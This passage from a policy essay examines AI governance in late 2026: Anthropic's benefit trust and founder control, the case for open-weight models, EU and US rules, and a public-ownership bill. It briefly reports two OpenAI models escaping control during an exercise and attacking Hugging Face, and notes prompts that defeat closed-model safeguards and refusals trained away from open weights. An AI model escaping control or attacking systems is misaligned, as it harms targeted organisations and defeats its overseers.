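**Removing the Trust.** Before the listing, nobody outside the company could say exactly how stockholders might end the Trust's power. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, but pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no clause in the charter then in force that let other stockholders override the Trust. The mechanism was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

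According to the Business Times column published on the eve of the listing, once the founders' share has gone, taking back the Trust's seats will require the support of 85% of all Class A shares. If there were 1,000 such shares, holders of 151 could block the removal by voting against it or by not voting, because the 85% applies to every share and not only to votes cast. Many small shareholders never vote, so this is a strong defence.

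It is less clear how the Trust could be removed while the founders' share exists. If removal required 85% of all general votes, the public could not do it alone, because it would hold at most 49.9%. The founders could, but they would also need about 70% of everyone else's votes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would explain why employees have their own voting class. Under either reading, outside investors could not remove the Trust without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, however, the Trust is rather poorly protected from the people whose decisions it exists to check.

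### What the Trust has done

The Trust gained its board seats slowly. In late 2023 it had elected one of five directors, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Its appointees became a majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston assessed the Trust's influence ahead of the listing and answered "Kinda" when asking whether it really elects most of the board.

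His caution was reasonable. By early October one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors on each side. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so for a time he could have decided any vote on which the Trust's directors and the others disagreed.

The Trust's other known directors are Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, who worked in Donald Trump's first White House. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

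The trustees have changed as well. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined as two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* reports that Stubbs was appointed in October 2026. The other trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who comes from global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

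Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, but none of the five trustees is a career AI safety researcher, as Paul Christiano was when he served. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, which is a fair description of its membership. The lack of safety researchers would matter much more if the trustees ever had to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release than if their main task is choosing sensible directors.

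The Trust has done little in public besides choosing directors and successors. It also advises the company's leaders in private. It has never publicly overruled management or removed a director.

### Whom the arrangement restrains

The founders' power draws criticism over both stockholder control and safety. The Business Times column reported that Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor who values companies, called the design "deviously self-serving" and wanted investors to demand a much larger discount. He objects that the founders have escaped the control of their stockholders, while people worried about safety object that they may have escaped the control of the Trust.

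Damodaran's complaint supports part of the case for mission-bound companies. If a leading expert on valuation thinks stockholders have too little power over Anthropic, the structure is probably stopping investors from forcing the company to put profit first, as its designers promised. Anthropic warns buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of their stock.

The founders' defenders can also point to Anthropic's decision to refuse the Pentagon, even though it hurt the company. In March 2026, during the dispute, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it usually keeps for firms tied to hostile governments. A California judge found in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, though an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. The Business Times columnist, who is critical of the structure, grants that the founders'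 control lets Dario Amodei refuse the Pentagon. Ordinary stockholders might have told him to settle.

The seven founders also share power, whereas Musk alone holds most of the votes at SpaceX. And they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Like the nonprofit manager in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder who will keep only 20 cents of each dollar has less reason to cut corners. The pledge is a weaker restraint than a ban on payouts, though, because giving away a fortune brings influence and admiration, which the founders might value nearly as much as the money.

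None of this helps if the founders are wrong. They have worked together for years, they run the company they are supposed to oversee, and they built it on the belief that it has to lead. A majority of them could honestly conclude that releasing a risky model serves humanity because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. The Trust exists for this situation, but the seventh board seat makes it least reliable here. Whitehead observes that older corporate rules use strong boards and succession plans to try to stop any individual from gaining unchecked control. But she concedes that most banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

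Anthropic designed the Trust to be slow, partly to reassure investors. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The Trust cannot dismiss a chief executive itself, but it elects much of the board, which can. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that the founders wanted stability, but that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

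Every step between the trustees and the chief executive makes a sudden dismissal less likely, as investors want, but also gives management more time to release a model before the trustees can act, which safety advocates want to prevent.

The trustees also depend on the company's staff for most of what they learn about a new model. Supporters can reply that the Trust's directors sit on the board and its safety and risk committee, where they can ask for test results and question the testers. But a drug company executive or a former White House official is unlikely to spot a gap in a safety test without help. They could hire experts who report to them and not to management. Before the listing, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (2026) that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery". He told HeadTopics'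 source that the Trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point.

The Trust's silence is hard to interpret. Directors who know that the trustees may replace them have a reason to behave well, so a strong trust might never have to use its power. But a weak trust that approves whatever management wants would leave the same public record. Outsiders also cannot check what powers the trustees have, because the agreement that sets them out is secret.

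Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but argue that effective oversight needs more. They say the overseers should be able to make decisions that bind the company, should apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, and should publish their decisions with reasons.

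The Trust's only binding decisions are about who sits on the board, and it doesn't publish reasons for them. The Oversight Board's members have an interest in recommending their own approach, which suits some decisions better than others. A ruling on a deleted post can be published in full, but a ruling on a dangerous AI model might have to leave out details that would help an attacker. Still, the trustees could publish a yearly account of what they asked for, what they received and whether they objected to anything. This would be a small burden on Anthropic and would help outsiders judge how strong the Trust is.

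Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive, HeadTopics reported. The pressure may come from financial obligations rather than stockholders. Anthropic has agreed to about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power, and the Business Times columnist points out that lenders can negotiate vetoes and reporting duties without owning shares. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that if a developer buys computing power for growth that arrives a year late, "you go bankrupt". A board in that position might release a faulty model to pay its bills, even if every director believed in the mission. Google and Amazon have no general votes on their Class N shares, but Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's computers and $110 billion on Amazon's, even if it doesn't use them.

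## The case for open release

Nonprofit boards and Anthropic's trustees protect the public only while they do their jobs, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they do. Advocates of open release want a safeguard that still works if the developer changes its priorities. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world hold copies that will run exactly as before even if the developer later dismisses its safety staff, drops its mission or goes bankrupt.

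### What a published model gives the public

Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are published instead of taking the developer's word for how it behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that some kinds of safety research require the weights, including work by one of its own teams.

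However, few open developers publish the training data that testers would need to trace a fault. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, none with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative requires (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Nonprofits such as Ai2 publish far more, but their models are weaker.

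A published model also stays available when a closed one might not. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restrictions did not last, but if a Canadian hospital had built its records system on Fable 5, it could have lost access to the model while they were in force. If the hospital had been running its own copy of an open model, it would have kept that model whatever a government asked of the developer.

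The most ambitious part of the argument is about power. Mark Zuckerberg made it in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). He argues that people want incompatible things, so no single system could serve them all and "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". In his view, safety has to come from a balance of power, as in a democracy, where people and institutions with competing interests check one another. In his example, a person who had the only superintelligent lawyer would win even bad cases, but the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to build powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons.

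This directly challenges the case for mission-bound companies. If Zuckerberg is right, a well-meaning developer with a large lead is still a danger, and choosing its directors more carefully doesn't help much. But most of his essay describes assistants that Meta would run for its users, free or at low cost. Those would let more people use AI, but Meta could still switch them off. Meta would give up that control only by publishing the weights, which Zuckerberg promised to do for "some" models.

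In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged American policymakers not to restrict open models. The signatories conceded that open weights carry distinct risks, but wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic was the only large developer of language models that did not sign, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight*. The signatories have their own interests. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia.

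### Open models in December 2026

The value of holding a copy of an open model depends on how good the open models are. If they were five years behind the closed ones, few people would want to keep a copy.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, it finds the first publicly available closed model that reached the same score on a common index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

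The lag shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. These figures compare models the public can use, so they leave out any stronger ones that closed developers have not released.

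Several large developers published model weights in the last months of 2026. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on October 15, three days after it unveiled two newer models whose weights it withheld, as ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports. Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Amazon released the 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo on December 1. Its licence allows commercial use within an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

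Few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home. It takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends serving it on at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of its index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most users therefore rent an open model from a company that hosts it.

Users who rent an open model from a hosting company are still protected if the developer withdraws its own service, because they can move to another host. How well they are protected depends on the licence. Any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This gives Meta a say in which large companies can host the model, and most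 users would depend on those companies. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit.

### What a developer cannot take back

If a developer discovers that its closed model helps strangers break into hospital computers, it can block the dangerous prompts, watch for people who try them, close their accounts or withdraw the model. If it has already published the model, it can release a repaired version, but attackers will keep using the old one.

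Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem of misuse, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this often takes very little computing power. The developer can't recall released weights, which protects users from the developer but also prevents it from protecting everyone else.

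AISI tested how much this matters for computer attacks. On 70 tasks that each required a specific hacking skill, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, at roughly $46 per attempt compared with $85 for the closed model. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

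Defenders therefore have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with abilities like those of today's closed models but without the safeguards. But the gap may not be closing steadily. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models at hacking, according to Aspen Digital.

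The difference in safeguards is sharper. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai can add protections to the service it hosts, but they don't apply when somebody runs the weights elsewhere.

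The safeguards of closed models can also be defeated. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of prompts that reliably do so for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who can already get help that way gains less from an open release. The relevant measure for policy is therefore a release's added risk, meaning the harm that would not have happened without it. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their added risk, but warned that this "could change for tomorrow's frontier". In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, he described open models as ungovernable once published. By then he was working for OpenAI, which about a week later signed the letter defending open models.

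None of these tests measures the added risk directly. They show what a model can do and which requests it will comply with, but not how many attacks followed from its release, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. The evidence is enough to establish that there is a danger, but too limited to estimate its size. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, because a developer that misjudges the risk cannot take back a published model.

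Zuckerberg overlooks this when he discusses biological weapons. He observes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and he would rather control physical materials than knowledge. If harmful cases appear, he says, "then we should adjust our strategy". That is reasonable for a model on Meta's own computers, but for a published model the adjustment would apply only to later releases.

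Defenders of open release can point to what happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In July 2026 two models from OpenAI, a closed developer, got out of control during an exercise and attacked it. The company's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, a model from another closed developer, Anthropic, but its safeguards got in the way because they could not distinguish the victims from attackers. The engineers then turned to GLM-5.2, which refused very little. The company's head of machine learning told CNBC that they contained the attack quickly after the switch, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

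Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the stronger argument, since Hugging Face employs some of the world's best AI engineers, while most hospitals struggle to keep their software up to date. Zuckerberg's example of the lawyers has the same weakness. Two sides in a lawsuit argue the same case before a judge who waits for both. An attacker can choose any hospital and needs only one gap in its defences, so giving attacker and hospital the same model doesn't make them equal.

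The incident does show that safeguards also harm some people. Closed developers could reduce this harm by giving verified defenders versions of their models that refuse fewer requests, but the defenders would then depend on the developers' approval.

### Whether openness binds the developer

OpenAI began with a worry much like Zuckerberg's. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI launched that December with a promise to share its research.

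The promise was weaker than it sounded. On January 2, 2016, less than a month after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He explained that the word "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", according to VentureBeat.

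The public learned of this exchange only in 2024, when OpenAI released it to rebut Musk's claim that the company had betrayed its founding agreement. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took it as proof that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That reading is a little harsh, since a founder who feared what others might do with a finished AI could have written much the same thing. But the researchers who joined OpenAI and the donors who gave to it because it was open did not know that its leaders already expected it to become less open.

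OpenAI followed Sutskever's plan. It published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but withheld those of GPT-3 and its successors. On August 5, 2025, it released open weights again with two gpt-oss models, but kept its strongest models closed. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-centre chip. Both models came without content filters, so users had to supply their own (Ruiz and Patel, *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*).

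Meta has changed course even faster. It published the Llama models for years, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in ProductGeeks' *Meta is getting personal..again*). In April 2026 Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it published a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised more (Mint, *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*). The open version of Muse Spark followed in October. Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will now approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. This might stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't oblige Meta to publish anything, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors.

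Publishing a model commits a developer to openness only for that model. People who downloaded Llama kept it when Meta turned to closed models, but a copy becomes less useful as newer models come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models at release and 93 days behind 29 days later. If every developer stopped publishing, the best publicly available model would fall another year behind every year unless someone else improved it.

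Outsiders can improve an open model by training it further, but they seldom do so for long. Research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads, and that users take up a new model and soon leave it for the next. Improving a leading model also takes far more money than most volunteers have.

Most open-weight developers publish because it suits their business. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Nvidia wants to sell hardware, IBM wants to sell consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google want customers for their cloud services. Developers change their terms as those interests change. Moonshot imposed stricter conditions on Kimi K3 than on Kimi K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model but not of a much smaller version. RedMonk also found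 that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, now more often for commercial reasons than for safety.

A developer could make a stronger promise by writing a duty to publish into its charter and giving someone the power to enforce it. But that duty would force the developer to release even a dangerous model unless the charter made an exception. The developer's board would probably decide when to use the exception, so the public would again be relying on the board.

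Advocates can reasonably reply that no single developer has to stay open as long as some capable developer does. When Meta turned to closed models in April 2026, Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models. By August, these made up seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to hundreds of models. This does protect the public against any one developer closing its models, but the protection depends heavily on companies that all answer to the Chinese government.

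In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, or with certain world-leading abilities. The controls would cover model weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control.

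The ministry also said it wanted to encourage open source. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that technology already public would be exempt, and that exports involving open-source development could go ahead once the exporter had registered them. The exemption covers models that Beijing could not recall. Developers would need a licence for their next model, even if officials granted it automatically. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover foreigners' access through websites and apps. If the automatic licences ever stopped, Chinese developers could therefore still sell foreigners access to their best models, but could no longer give them the models themselves.

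The draft did not stop releases at once. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later. But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, a first for a draft of the list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the early registration duty as a way for officials to gather information before deciding what to license.

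Governments can also target a model's users. In July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Ball thought a ban was unnecessary because vague guidance from each agency would create enough legal risk to deter regulated companies. Under such a policy, an American hospital would still have its copy of Kimi K3, but its lawyers might tell it to stop using the model.

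## The case for relying on law or public ownership instead

Charitable control, mission locks and open weights are voluntary, and some developers adopt none of them. If a hospital loses its records in an attack by one company's model, another company's careful governance does not help it. Some people conclude that nobody's safety should depend on a company's charter. Some of them want governments to set binding rules for every developer, while others want the public to own the developers or fund its own models.

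### Binding rules

A penalty gives a charity as much reason as a company to avoid a bad decision. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

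Suppose the developer that would lose a billion dollars by delaying its faulty model has a turnover of $50 billion. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so the developer would delay if it were certain of being fined that much. If it saw a 50% chance of that fine, it would expect to lose $750 million and might release the model anyway. The fine therefore deters only if the Commission is likely to discover the fault. The power to withdraw a model may matter more, because it removes the European sales that made an early release attractive.

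The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This could be a serious gap, because a law aimed at products may not cover an accident in a developer's own laboratory. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and that one of the two OpenAI models involved was an internal prototype.

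California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written shortly before the bill passed, large developers must publish their safety policies and risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially with the state, and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what the delay would cost in the example. The law gives no official the power to stop a release, but an engineer who knows about the fault can report it with some legal protection. The law also makes public some information that a public benefit corporation may otherwise share only with its stockholders.

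CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety plans in the laws and bills of California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further. The federal government would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

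### Stronger institutions

Rules for developers would still leave capable models in many people's hands. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) starts from the expectation that such models will stay widely available. The three researchers, who announced a nonprofit research organisation called STABL in November 2026, consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which grouped AI with electricity and the internet.

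Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to sweep existing institutions aside and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to keep AI from disturbing them. The first group includes many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. In medicine, for example, people who predict that AI will soon cure most diseases forget that clinical trials take years. Those who point this out usually stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues think the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They want regulators themselves to change, so their position is not simply a call for more regulation.

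They favour many kinds of safety defence and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives practical examples: replacing old software in critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Up-to-date software makes a hospital safer from every model, including an open one that nobody can recall.

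This is probably the best answer to the problem of published weights, but it is slow and somebody has to pay for it. It also works better against some dangers than others. Anthropic concedes that comparable defences against AI systems that escape their developers' control are much less developed. Even if hospitals defended themselves well, the developers' owners would still keep the profits and make the decisions.

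### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving a public fund half the stock of large AI companies. His U.S. Senate bill of June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with yearly receipts above $200 million from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the Treasury, reducing the existing owners' stake from the whole company to half. If the company later gave its staff ten new shares, it would owe the fund another ten. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would first have to separate its AI business from the rest.

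Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own stock in the companies. The commissioners would elect as many directors as the public's shares allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the other owners' expense. The bill expressly exempts them from the duty to balance three interests that applies to directors of a public benefit corporation.

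With half the votes, the public could defeat any proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one on its own. Stockholders seldom vote on whether to release a model, so most of the public's influence would come through its directors. If those directors held half the board seats and the release of the faulty model came to a vote, they could block it.

The bill would require Anthropic to issue new shares in every existing class, in proportion. Read literally, it would give the fund a second Class T share and a second Class F share, and so half the voting power now held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and half that held by the founders. The Trust could probably no longer elect its directors without the government's agreement.

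Under Bernie Sanders's bill, Congress could spend up to 5% of the AI sovereign wealth fund's average value each year, less costs. His Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would start at more than $1,000 per person. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders said the money would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Since the other stockholders would receive the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to get $350 billion. The public might therefore wait many years for the income, although it would gain its votes at once.

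The votes could make a real difference to safety. If delaying the faulty model cost a company a billion dollars in profit, the public's half of the loss would be about $1.50 per person, and the commissioners would personally lose no more than anyone else. A fund that owned half of every American frontier developer would also have little reason to care which of them was ahead. Anthropic's founders fear that a less careful rival will overtake them, and a common owner could ask all the American developers to wait together. But Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates competing companies, and a joint delay might well count as coordination. Chinese developers would also be outside the fund.

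American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that officials would use their board seats for political ends and that other directors would give in for fear of retribution. Suppliers might win contracts through good relations with the White House instead of good products. A company could also use its government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds that an enormous number of businesses could be called AI companies.

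Public ownership of big AI companies has support beyond the left. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% of the American adults polled supported it. President Trump has spoken of giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The disagreement is mostly about how much control the public should have. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than OpenAI's chief executive and give the public the ability to "say no".

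### Models built with public money

Governments can also pay for models directly. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. The research programme behind Apertus had a grant of more than 20 million Swiss francs, plus time on a public supercomputer that would have cost a private customer a great deal more.

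In the Apertus team's technical report, the larger model performed about as well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which had been released 14 months earlier. The best open models of December 2026 are far stronger than either.

A hospital that wants to translate letters or summarise records may not need a model stronger than Apertus. With Apertus, it would not depend on any company's business plans and could check what the model was trained on. But a public model does not restrain the private developers working at the frontier, where the risks are greatest. To replace them, a government would need a similar budget, and by mid-2026 Anthropic alone had raised several thousand times the Swiss grant.

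### What governments get wrong

Passing laws takes time. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft on AI in June 2026, then split it into separate bills because up to eight House committees would otherwise have had to consider it. By mid-September, eleven bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The federal government has also worked against state AI laws, which Trump ordered agencies to challenge in December 2025, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

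Even a law passed promptly can soon become outdated. Ball pointed out in 2025 that many proposals defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Developers then found ways to improve models greatly in a later stage of training, and many of the proposed thresholds did not cover the improved models. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Under his plan, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Several certifiers could try different standards and revise them faster than a legislature could. They might also compete by being lenient, so his plan includes safeguards against this.

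Industry can capture the rule-makers too. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 the White House shared draft safety standards with the frontier developers and took their comments, but had not published a draft for anyone else by the end of the month. Officials need the developers' technical knowledge, but outsiders couldn't tell which changes were made for technical reasons and which were favours to the developers. Companies also spend heavily on elections. Meta put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 midterms and later withdrew $25 million, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

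A government may also misuse its powers, or the technology itself. Four months after the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, the June restrictions on the company's models forced it to suspend them for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Whether or not the suspension was justified, a government in a dispute with a developer could use a safety power to punish it. Public ownership would increase this danger. If half of Anthropic's votes had been publicly held, an administration that had won over the commissioners could have used those votes to press the company to accept the Pentagon's terms.

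Finally, developers make many decisions that rule-makers don't foresee. Ball lists tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for, such as checking training data for security weaknesses and researching ways to control a model. A law can require engineers to test for dangerous behaviour, but an inspector will struggle to tell whether they looked hard or stopped when the results were good enough. The regulator is in much the same position as the hospital patient in the theory of contract failure. This suggests a division of labour in which the law punishes failures that an inspector can prove and the developer's structure influences how carefully people work when nobody can check.

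### When developers ask for rules

The two approaches may also support each other politically. A developer that takes its mission seriously has a reason to lobby for rules, especially in a competitive market, because a rule that binds every developer lets it stay careful without falling behind competitors. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that without the law developers would face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure.

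Anthropic's earlier record gives this view some support. In 2024 it obtained changes to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that later failed, then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). In 2025 it angered the White House by lobbying Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (2025). It also backed a Massachusetts safety bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI answers to a charity, so a mission lock doesn't determine which side a developer will take on regulation.

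In its June 2026 policy paper, Anthropic asked for federal power to block dangerous models and for fines tied to revenue. It also said that Congress should not override state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals. On October 16, Politico revealed a draft bill the company had been showing members of Congress. The table compares the draft with the other rules.

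| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
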